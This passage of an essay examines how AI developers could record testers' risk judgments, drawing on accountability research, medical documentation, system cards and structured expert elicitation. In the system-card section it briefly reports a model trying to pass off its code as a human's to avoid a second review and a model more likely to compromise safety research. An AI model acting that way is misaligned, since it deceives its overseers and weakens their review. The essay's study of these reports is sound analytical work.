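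Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. When they averaged each group's forecasts, the group accountable for accuracy scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297, and the group accountable for method 0.330. The gap between the accuracy and method groups grew over the ten months. The gap was much smaller among individual forecasters, at about 0.02.

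Forecasters who were not accountable for anything scored 0.411, compared with 0.282 for a similar group accountable for accuracy. This comparison is weaker because the first group had received no training and the groups were not well matched. In a separate comparison, however, training made no significant difference to the averaged forecasts.

People accountable for their method wrote more persuasive explanations than people accountable for accuracy. Readers changed their own forecasts after seeing 10.6% of the first group's explanations, compared with 8.2% of the second group's. When readers changed a forecast, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. A company that rewards well-argued assessments may therefore get assessments that are more convincing but no more accurate, and outside reviewers who see only the written argument would be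 unable to tell.

The tournament's conditions favored outcome accountability. More than 130 questions had clear answers within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. A company cannot score beliefs about catastrophes this way, but it can score smaller predictions, such as how an uplift trial will turn out or whether a second team will find a way around a safeguard. It could hold testers accountable for the accuracy of those predictions and for their method of judging catastrophic risk, much like the mixed group.

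Intelligence agencies face a similar choice between judging analysts on their results and judging them on their method. Tetlock and Mellers discuss the drawbacks of each in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Analysts judged only on results can improve their scores by choosing easy questions or claiming that their wrong answers were nearly right. If they are judged only on method, they may follow it mechanically and spend their effort on looking rigorous.

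Tetlock and Mellers also point out that when the evidence is truly ambiguous, pressure only changes which errors people make and cannot remove them. For example, an analyst who fears missing a hidden weapons program will raise more false alarms. If an AI company criticizes testers for every unnecessary delay but never for a missed danger, they will probably give fewer warnings without getting any better at telling safe models from dangerous ones.

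### The order of steps in an AI assessment

These findings suggest that testers should first take notes while using the model, then rate it privately, then write down their reasons, and then discuss it with colleagues. Different evidence supports each step, and none of the experiments involved people judging whether an AI model was dangerous.

Testers' notes should contain observations, such as "it agreed with me after I changed my mind twice", along with the relevant transcript. Testers can decide later what the behavior means. The best support for this approach is the finding, mostly from laboratory tasks, that thinking aloud does little harm.

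The evidence for recording the rating before the reasons comes mainly from students judging jam, courses and faces. The wine study is an exception, and in it describing the wine did not harm the judgments of people with training. The most skilled specialists may therefore be harmed least by having to write an explanation, although wine tasters are trained partly to describe wine, and virologists have no comparable training in describing chatbots. A rating takes a few seconds, so a developer loses little by asking for it first, even if the effect is small.

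Collecting ratings before discussion has somewhat broader support, because the advertising study found that professionals also adapt to the people they answer to. Formal methods for eliciting probabilities also use private first estimates. The evidence for scoring predictions comes from volunteer forecasters who were mostly well educated and had practiced for months, but whose jobs did not depend on the results.

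Patil and colleagues note that asking people to "justify" a view sounds like an accusation, while asking them to "help us to understand" it sounds like curiosity. They consider it plausible that such signals affect how people think, but say that researchers have not fully investigated this. A developer could easily use the friendlier wording. It could also ask testers to list the weaknesses of their own ratings, as students in the mock trials did with their own cases.

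AI companies could test on their own staff whether it matters if testers give their rating or their reasons first. They would randomly assign testers to one order or the other, plant faults in some of the models, and compare how many faults each group caught and how many false alarms it raised. The experiment would need about 150 independent judgments of faulty models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points, the size found in the second round of the face experiment. Few companies have that many expert testers, so several would probably have to run the experiment together.

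## What happened to medical notes when doctors had to document more

Doctors in the United States have had to document their work for decades, in far greater numbers than any experiment could include. After each visit, a doctor writes a progress note covering the patient's complaints, the examination, the likely diagnosis and the plan. Many doctors complain that these notes have become longer and less useful.

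### Billing, lawsuits and software

Until 2021, the fee for an office visit depended partly on how many items the note contained, such as the body systems the doctor had asked about and examined. A note that read "sore throat, probably viral, rest" might tell the next doctor enough but would not support a higher fee. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* says such numerical standards encouraged copying and box-checking.

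Doctors also write notes with a possible lawsuit in mind. Hospitals teach them that anything they did not document will be treated as not done, because the note may be the best evidence years later. A 2009 law encouraged hospitals and practices to adopt electronic records, which made long notes easy to produce. Doctors could copy an old note or use a template that fills in medication lists and normal findings.

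Downing, Bates and Longhurst (2018) reported in *Physician Burnout in the Electronic Health Record Era* that American notes were nearly four times as long as notes in other countries where doctors used the same company's software. Software alone therefore does not explain the length. The difference suggests that something about American medicine contributes, but the comparison can't separate the effect of billing from that of lawsuits. Evidence on the effect of lawsuits comes mostly from doctors' own accounts.

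### How much of the text was new

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 2.7 million notes from a medical center in Oregon. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. The share of text identical to the same author's previous note on the patient rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. In 2018, people typed 29% of the text, while 56% came from templates and 15% from copying.

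Notes for visits at the second-highest billing level were 28% longer than notes for visits one level down. That fits the billing explanation, although sicker patients need both longer notes and more expensive visits. Rule and colleagues also calculated that a clinician who joined in 2018 would write notes 26% longer than a similar colleague who joined in 2005. They could not say why, but newcomers may have learned that long notes were normal.

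Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) conducted the largest study, *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*. They searched 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system for any run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Half of the text was duplicate, and in four common types of note the share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020. A physician with ten typical patients in a day would have had at least 85 pages to review.

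Steinkamp and colleagues think copying is a rational response to badly designed records. Each visit requires a new document, so a doctor who wants an important fact to stay visible has to copy it into each one. Notes on telephone calls repeated little, but they averaged only 42 new words, and a reader would have to open about ten of them to learn much. A ban on copying could therefore scatter information across even more documents. Two of the three researchers had ties to medical software companies, which might profit from a redesign. Still, doctors, nurses and therapists all copied heavily, so individual laziness is a poor explanation.

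Documentation also leaves doctors less time for patients. In *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky et al., 2016), observers followed 57 physicians for 430 hours. The physicians spent 27% of their working day with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work. Some of that work, such as ordering tests, is necessary however long the notes are. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy* cites an estimate that doctors spend about 40% of their time in the record on documentation.

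### Whether patients came to harm

Good evidence shows that required text can be false. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl et al., 2019) compared nine emergency medicine trainees' notes with what they did during 180 observed patient visits. Observation and audio recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the body systems the trainees said they had asked about and 53.2% of those they said they had examined. Observers could have missed a quick glance at a patient's skin, and nine trainees may not be typical. But the gap is large enough that an auditor who counted items in the notes would have learned little about how thorough the trainees were.

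The evidence that copying injures patients is weaker. In *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (2013), Singh and colleagues reviewed 190 diagnostic errors. They found copied text in the notes for 7.4% of the errors and judged that copying mistakes had contributed to about a third of those, or five errors. Because they did not compare these cases with correctly diagnosed visits, the study cannot show how much copying raises the risk of error. They could also have missed cases in which a doctor overlooked a finding because the record was too long to read. Rule and colleagues did not link long notes to patients' outcomes, and Steinkamp and colleagues argued that duplication causes harm but did not measure that harm.

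### After the billing rules changed

In January 2021, Medicare relaxed the rules for office visits. Doctors could choose the billing level based on the time they spent or the complexity of their decisions, and the number of items in the history and examination no longer counted. Emergency medicine followed in 2023. The new rules emphasized the doctor's reasoning, much as Anthropic's current policy calls for an argument in place of fixed tests.

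Apathy and colleagues (2022), in *Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change*, studied more than 300,000 clinicians and found no meaningful change in note length in the first months after the guideline change. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use* followed 18,392 physicians and found that documentation time per visit eventually fell by 7 to 16 seconds, depending on the specialty. It had already been falling slightly before the change, so the new rules may not have caused the drop.

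The old templates were still in the software, and doctors could still be sued. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* points out that the work may have become less tiring even though it took nearly as long. Even so, a regulator that gives AI developers a long list of required items should not expect the documents to shrink when it later drops the list.

### Software that writes the note

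Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that the scribes cut documentation time by 69% in a simulation. Savings in real clinics have been smaller. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a 2025 review, describes a group of 3,442 physicians. Users' time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, while nonusers' time fell from 5.0 to 4.7 over the same period, so the scribe may have saved only about 12 seconds per visit.

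Doctors may value the relief that scribes provide more than the time they save. A 2026 review, *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, summarizes a randomized trial in which two commercial scribes improved doctors' well-being and one also made the work feel less demanding.

AI scribes lengthen notes in some settings and shorten them in others. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026) compared consultations before and after doctors adopted a scribe, and found that it saved 43 seconds of documentation per consultation but made the notes longer. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) found that notes in an emergency department were about 690 characters shorter with a scribe. Emergency notes written without a scribe were very long, at around 11,000 characters, so the software may have replaced bulky templates. Neither study randomly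 assigned doctors to use a scribe.

In general practice, using scribes also led to notes with more signs and plans but fewer symptoms. The scribes' summaries were sometimes inaccurate and often missed nonverbal cues, so doctors had to check every one.

AI developers could easily use their own models the same way, to turn a tester's rating and a few remarks into a page of reasons. The page might be clear and plausible, but it would be weak evidence of what the tester thought.

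### Records that helped

Some documentation improves care. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine hospitals that trained young doctors to hand over patients in a fixed format, both aloud and in writing. The format covers how ill the patient is, what remains to be done and what might go wrong. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%. The study had no comparison hospitals, and the program included a lot of training, so the written format accounts for only part of the improvement. But the format's designers chose the items that a particular reader, the doctor taking over that night, would need.

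Better templates can help too. Rule and colleagues describe a study at several hospitals in which a standard template and some teaching led trainees to write shorter, better and more timely notes. Researchers who developed such templates advise against importing long lists automatically and suggest prompts that require the doctor to write something new.

Records also let outsiders find mistakes. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed 22,889 patients who had read their own notes. About one in five reported an error, and 42% of those considered it serious. Patients can be wrong about medicine, but they can recognize errors about their own symptoms, such as which knee hurts. Giving patients access may make notes somewhat longer. According to *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation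 change?*, cancer doctors' progress notes grew by about five sentences after patients gained access, although their notes on first visits did not.

### What fills a 319-page system card

Most AI models have very little documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that a third of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, had no model card (a description of the model). The median card was 238 words long. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from the site and found that about 65 mentioned safety tests, often superficially.

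Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long. The company's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had 122 pages, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

| Pages | Claude 4 models (May 2025) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole card | 122 | 319 | Just over 210 |
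| Catastrophic risk and hacking tests | 36 | 54 | 45 |
| Alignment assessment | 29 | 119 | 49 |

Nearly half of the growth up to June came from the alignment assessment, which included many separate tests, such as whether the model detected that it was being tested. Copying therefore can't explain most of the extra length. Another 90 pages covered the model's welfare and general capabilities, which are less relevant to whether it crossed a threshold. Judging by the table of contents, the sections that state and explain the risk conclusions take up about eight pages, or 2.5% of the card. This count is rough because Anthropic also interprets individual results as it reports them.

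Some text is copied between the June and September cards. The paragraph on crowd workers, people hired to rate and test models, differs by one word and two commas, and the definition of the threshold for known weapons is identical. Repeating a definition is useful because it lets readers see that the standard has not changed.

Other repetition is more of a problem. In its list of methods for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the heading "Expert red teaming and uplift trials", but it describes no uplift trial among that model's human-run tests. The heading looks like a leftover from June, when the company did run such trials. The company also wrote that it had used the final version of the model for all the evaluations in the section, but two pages later it said that red teamers had generally used an earlier version. These errors are less serious than an invented physical examination, but a reader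 who saw only the claim about the final version would be wrong about which version the experts had generally tested.

Experienced readers may be the most likely to overlook such things. Mowshowitz says he has reviewed so many cards that he concentrates on what is new, and in November he dismissed the chapter on training in one sentence because it had not meaningfully changed. That is a sensible way to read a long document, but someone reading this way could easily miss a changed word in a familiar paragraph.

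### Self-protection

It is harder to tell how much of a card is there to protect the company. In September Anthropic reported, "for completeness", a test of whether models can evade DNA order screening, although it doubted that the results revealed much about real danger and planned to drop the test. A doctor might list an irrelevant normal finding for the same reason. But if Anthropic had left the test out without comment, readers might have suspected a bad result, so including it was reasonable.

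A long card can also make bad news easier to miss. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research group Simula, compared the June card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concluded that Anthropic had reported several declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. In a British government test, for example, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The card's executive summary omits this result and describes the model's behavior as roughly comparable to that of a recent predecessor. Simula also lists worse handling of self-harm, but the summary does mention that, so the criticism is only partly fair.

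### Where the comparison breaks down

Doctors write millions of notes, and often nobody reads one closely, whereas a leading AI developer publishes perhaps a dozen cards a year and critics go through them within days. The June card originally described a safeguard that would reduce the model's help, without telling the user, with building rival AI systems. Readers objected, and two days after publication the company's changelog recorded a replacement that users could see.

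Nobody pays a developer for each item in a system card either, and the nearest equivalent is a scorecard that rates the cards. The Future of Life Institute lists the length of each company's card and the number of pages on each subject, while *AI Transparency Atlas* grades cards on how completely they cover a set of categories. Such ratings put useful pressure on developers that disclose almost nothing. But if the ratings became important to investors or regulators, companies would have a reason to fill every category even when they had nothing to say.

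Outsiders could check for bloat by running Steinkamp and colleagues' ten-word method on each pair of successive cards. They would need to separate repeated definitions from repeated reasoning, because only repeated reasoning suggests that nobody thought afresh about the new model. The method also misses paraphrases. In June, for example, Anthropic wrote that the test version's occasional reluctance to help with dangerous biology did not significantly affect its conclusions. It gave the same reassurance in September in different words, and referred readers to the June card.

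Length alone would be a poor target. The September card was about a third shorter than the June one, partly because Anthropic left out evidence of the kind an outsider could have challenged. In June it took about eight pages to detail five failures of Mythos 5 and four examples of staff using it, including one case in which the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. In September it summarized the new model's weaknesses in about a page.

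Developers could instead save space by not repeating material that rarely changes. Steinkamp and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep lasting information in one shared document with a full history of changes. Anthropic could do this with its definitions and test methods, and note in each new card what had changed since the last. It would have to keep every old version public so that a reviewer could see how a threshold was defined when someone decided that a model had not crossed it.

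## Recording expert judgment as probabilities through structured elicitation

A tester who considers a model "probably safe" could write a page of reasons or record a 3% chance of serious trouble. The number takes up one line in a system card, and outsiders can eventually check it. If events that the tester rates at 3% keep happening a third of the time, anyone with a list of the predictions and results can show that the tester is overconfident. Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right.

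Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, scoring and combining numerical judgments from several experts. Risk analysts have used it for nuclear power plants and volcanoes, where they also had to give advice before they had enough data. It requires much finer answers than Anthropic's February survey, whose lowest option covered every probability below 50%.

### The IDEA protocol

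*A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a procedure for use in conservation work. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". An AI developer could use the same procedure to estimate the chance that an outside team will get past a model's biology safeguards within two weeks.

1. **Investigate.** Each expert reads the same material and answers alone, giving the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. The range comes first so that the best guess does not pull it in. If the question is about a quantity, experts also state how confident they are that the true value lies in their range.
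2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the experts one another's answers. They compare evidence and find out whether they understood the question the same way, for example whether one harmful reply counts as getting past the safeguards. They do not have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again, anonymously, so nobody has to give way to a senior colleague or defend an earlier number in public.
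4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second answers with a mathematical rule, such as an average.

Under the IDEA protocol, all 16 people in Anthropic's February survey would have discussed the question and each given two answers.

Discussion could make experts' errors more alike, which would reduce the benefit of asking several people. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, reports data on this from a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 participants used IDEA to answer 155 questions about world events, though nobody answered more than 96. Their answers were about as closely related before the discussion as after it. However, the participants ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts and mostly worked online, and colleagues in one company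 may influence one another more.

In the older Delphi method, experts answer questionnaires separately over several rounds, and a facilitator shares the group's answers anonymously. Delphi originally aimed at consensus, but Hanea and colleagues point out that answers can converge without becoming more accurate. Feedback seems to help more when it includes the reasons behind the answers. Experts also have more trouble clearing up misunderstandings when they cannot talk to one another.

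In the Sheffield method, or SHELF, experts also begin alone, but then meet and try to agree on what a neutral observer would believe after hearing them all. HSTalks' *Expert Knowledge Elicitation with SHELF* describes the result as a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is.

The group therefore ends with one shared distribution. A decision maker may find that convenient, but an auditor cannot rerun the conversation that produced it, and a minority who thought the danger much greater can be invisible in the final answer. IDEA suits a safety decision better because it keeps a record of every expert's final estimate.

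### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the classical model to measure how good the experts are, which none of these procedures does. It adds calibration questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not know them.

For each question, experts give three values that they believe the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many questions should fall into the intervals in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

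The analyst counts the proportions s that actually occurred. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch by the relative information:

I(s | p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero if the proportions match exactly. Multiplying it by twice the number of questions gives a test statistic that roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

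Suppose two experts each answer ten questions.

| | Shares in the four intervals | Relative information | Test statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.31 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| Expert B | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.78 | 15.7 | 0.001 |

For Expert A, each outer interval contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277, and each inner interval contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.122. The four terms add up to 0.31, and 2 × 10 × 0.31 = 6.2.

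Expert A's ranges missed the truth four times in ten, when they should have missed about once. A score of 0.10 would pass the usual 5% test because there were only ten questions. The same proportions over 20 questions would score about 0.006 and fail. A developer that scores its testers on ten questions can therefore identify someone as bad as Expert B but could easily miss milder overconfidence.

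An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke also scores informativeness, which is how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with an even spread over the possible values. Suppose two experts estimate what percentage of novices will complete a laboratory task. A answers 10, 40 and 80, and B answers 20, 30 and 40. Compared with an even spread from 0 to 100, A's information score is about 0.13 and B's is about 1.16.

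Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. If the other nine answers were about as wide, A would get about nine times B's weight, despite being far vaguer. The analyst also gives no weight to experts below a minimum calibration score, which is chosen to make the combined forecast score as well as possible. The analyst then takes a weighted average of both experts' answers to the questions of real interest.

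Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether this scheme rewards experts for answering every question honestly. Cooke proved that honesty gives the best expected score in the long run, across a whole set of questions. Experts normally answer them all before learning any results. In an AI company, results would arrive month by month, and a tester whose ranges had never missed could deliberately give one that would miss, to bring the proportion of misses closer to 10%. The company could prevent this by collecting answers in batches and revealing results only after a batch was complete.

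### Whether weighting improves the forecast

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, with 4 to 21 experts each. They reported that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, so expertise in a subject evidently does not make someone good at stating how uncertain they are.

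Weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies when the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them, which is an easy test to pass. Colson and Cooke ran a fairer test by setting the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and testing the forecast on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur about one time in 1,000.

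The performance-weighted forecast scored less than half as well as the equally weighted one in one study and more than seven times as well in another. On average, the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated on new questions, but they scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. Giving up some calibration for more information is reasonable for many decisions. But when a developer wants to rule out a catastrophe, a range that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide, so I would not assume that the forecast that does better on Cooke's combined score is the safer choice.

 

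Earlier tests gave mixed results. Clemen looked at 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. These researchers removed one calibration question at a time and predicted it from the others, a method that Colson and Cooke consider biased. For example, suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin has landed equally often on each side. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tails result makes the first expert look better and increases that expert's weight, so the new forecast gives the removed result only a 32% chance.

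The objection is sound, but Cooke invented the method he is defending, and with ten calibration questions, his own test checks the forecast against only two at a time. Hanea and colleagues report that other critics doubt anyone can measure stable differences between experts well enough to base weights on them. An AI developer with a dozen testers and a short list of scored questions should probably begin with equal weights, publish the individual scores, and show how the answer would change if the testers were weighted by their scores.

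### From hacking puzzles to the risk of an attack

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried using the IDEA protocol to estimate AI risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) examined what a score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, implies about real attacks. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware for an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%.

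The experts considered five puzzles of increasing difficulty, assuming each time that the puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. They estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

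The experts worked in two groups, whose views diverged. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development is messy and that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of ability to do it. A better score on the same test would not settle this disagreement, but an uplift trial might. A developer that had recorded only the average estimate would not have known it needed such a trial.

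Murray and colleagues also published individual answers, showing the first estimate, the reason and the revision side by side. One expert started at 75% for the easiest puzzle and revised this to 30% without writing a reason. Another gave 60% for a harder puzzle because solving it looked very impressive, "even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on at every stage". A reader who sees that reason can give the estimate less weight, but would have no basis for doing so from the number alone.

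The record is incomplete, though. Nine experts attended, two left halfway through, and the researchers then excluded two of the remaining seven for misunderstanding the question. The published table has rows for only seven people, so it seems to leave out the excluded answers, and the estimates for the harder puzzles seem to rest on five experts. Excluding people who misread a question is reasonable, but outsiders still need to see their answers.

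SaferAI and colleagues later extended the approach to whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one ransomware scenario had ten risk factors and five levels of model ability, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates and reasons. With two rounds, this took weeks or months. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the experts therefore worked separately over a longer period instead of in one meeting.

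Developers now release models faster than that. But the estimates are for levels of ability, so a developer can look up the estimate for a new model's level without reconvening the panel. Once a model solves the hardest task on the list, the panel has to start again with a harder test.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a quicker alternative that replaces the human panel with language models. It cites an earlier experiment in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's. A panel of language models might help draft questions or find missing arguments, but it cannot replace testers' judgments of a new model, because testers are asked for judgments based on having used it.

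No developer appears to have published a structured elicitation of its own staff's judgments in 2026. The closest examples come from outside researchers.

### Estimates of biological risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

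An estimate of a fivefold increase in risk is easier to use than a statement that models "could significantly help" an attacker, because a developer can compare it with the benefits of release or ask how much a safeguard would reduce it. But no one can check the estimate's accuracy soon enough to be useful. At 1.5% a year, it would take more than a century to have an 80% chance of seeing even one such epidemic.

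The institute came closer to a real test in a study for Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had 77 people, including superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

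| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, largely because they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed even without AI. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise, since virologists seldom see complete beginners at work. The trial suggests that a red teamer's rating of how much a model helps a novice needs a check from someone other than a virologist. However, the groups were too small and the differences between them too uncertain to show that forecasters should replace specialists.

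### Forecasts of AI progress

Experts expected too much of AI in the laboratory trial, but most have underestimated the speed of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
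| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

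Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. A panel that left out company staff to avoid bias would therefore have forecast progress less accurately. But company leaders have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, and progress was fast in these months. The same commercial interest favors a lower estimate when they judge whether their own model has crossed a threshold.

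Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, so panels did not underestimate everything. Todd's comparison also covers few questions, and most of them depend on the same trend, so one wrong belief can cause errors in many forecasts. He attributes many of his own errors to doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue.

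Cooke's formula treats each answer as separate evidence, which is a problem when the answers rise and fall together. If ten benchmark results all came in above an expert's 95% point, the calibration score would be practically zero, even though the expert might have made only one mistake. A developer should choose more varied calibration questions, for example by mixing questions about benchmarks, safeguards, human trials and user complaints.

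Experts overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory and underestimated its progress in mathematics, so a developer cannot correct a panel by moving every answer in the same direction. It needs scores showing how accurate experts have been on the particular kind of question being asked.

### Whether near-term questions can stand in for catastrophes

Since nobody can calibrate experts on catastrophes, developers have to score experts' near-term predictions, such as the result of an uplift trial or how often a model will hide a mistake in 1,000 test sessions. An early study with Cooke's method found that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance in their own field, so the calibration questions need to be close to the judgment being elicited.

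Forecasters who do well on a closely related near-term question may still disagree widely about the risk of a catastrophe. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about both the trial and the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median was 0.18%, but the middle half still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

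The trial results changed some forecasters' estimates. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing them, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. This suggests that forecasters consider such trials only moderately relevant to the danger. Their answers also became more alike, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, and as with Delphi, agreement does not show that the forecasts are accurate.

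Near-term questions can support part of a risk estimate. If a developer breaks a catastrophe into steps, as SaferAI did with cyberattacks, it can score experts on steps such as getting past a safeguard or completing a protocol. Other steps, such as how many people would attempt an attack, will remain unscored. A report should mark which steps were scored, because an overall estimate that depends on even one untested number is still a guess.

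A good score for predicting ordinary behavior is also weak evidence that a tester can predict a model that behaves differently when the stakes are high. Testers who had correctly predicted a model's behavior in a thousand routine sessions could all be wrong about the same rare situation. Planting known faults in some test versions would help here, as it would with a log of testers' flags.

### What to record and what an auditor could check

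For each question, a developer would need to keep:

- the exact wording, including how and when someone will decide the answer
- who took part, how long each person had used the model, and who declined or dropped out
- each person's first range, best guess and reason, with the time
- the main arguments from the discussion
- each person's second estimate and any remaining dissent
- all excluded answers, with the reason for excluding them
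- the rule for combining answers and the probability that would trigger a safeguard, both set beforehand
- the eventual result and each person's score, where a result exists.

The rule for combining experts' estimates can greatly change the result. If three experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%, the median is 0.1% and the average is 1.7%. A company that chose between them after seeing the answers could change its estimate 17-fold without changing any expert's judgment. The average is usually the more cautious choice for a rare disaster, because one expert's high estimate raises it even when the others see little danger.

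An auditor with this record could recalculate the combined estimate and every calibration score. If the developer had deposited the first answers with an outsider, the auditor could confirm that nobody changed them after the launch decision. The auditor could also compare the list of participants with the people who had used the model most, and interview anyone whose estimate changed a lot. Finally, the auditor could use agreement statistics to check whether the experts agreed more than they would by chance.

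The record would not prove that people wrote what they believed. An employee who knows that 5% triggers a safeguard can write 4%. An auditor could look for an unusual number of answers just below the trigger, or ask the same people privately and compare their answers. Employees who habitually shade their answers would also become less calibrated on scored questions over time, but scoring will never reveal shading in their estimates of catastrophic risk itself.

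## How far independent experts agree about the same model

Developers can check immediately whether their experts agree about a risk, but they can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether the experts are right. If two qualified people answer the same factual question about a model differently, at least one is wrong, even if both explain their reasons well. A developer that asked only one of them would not know that its conclusion depended on whom it asked.

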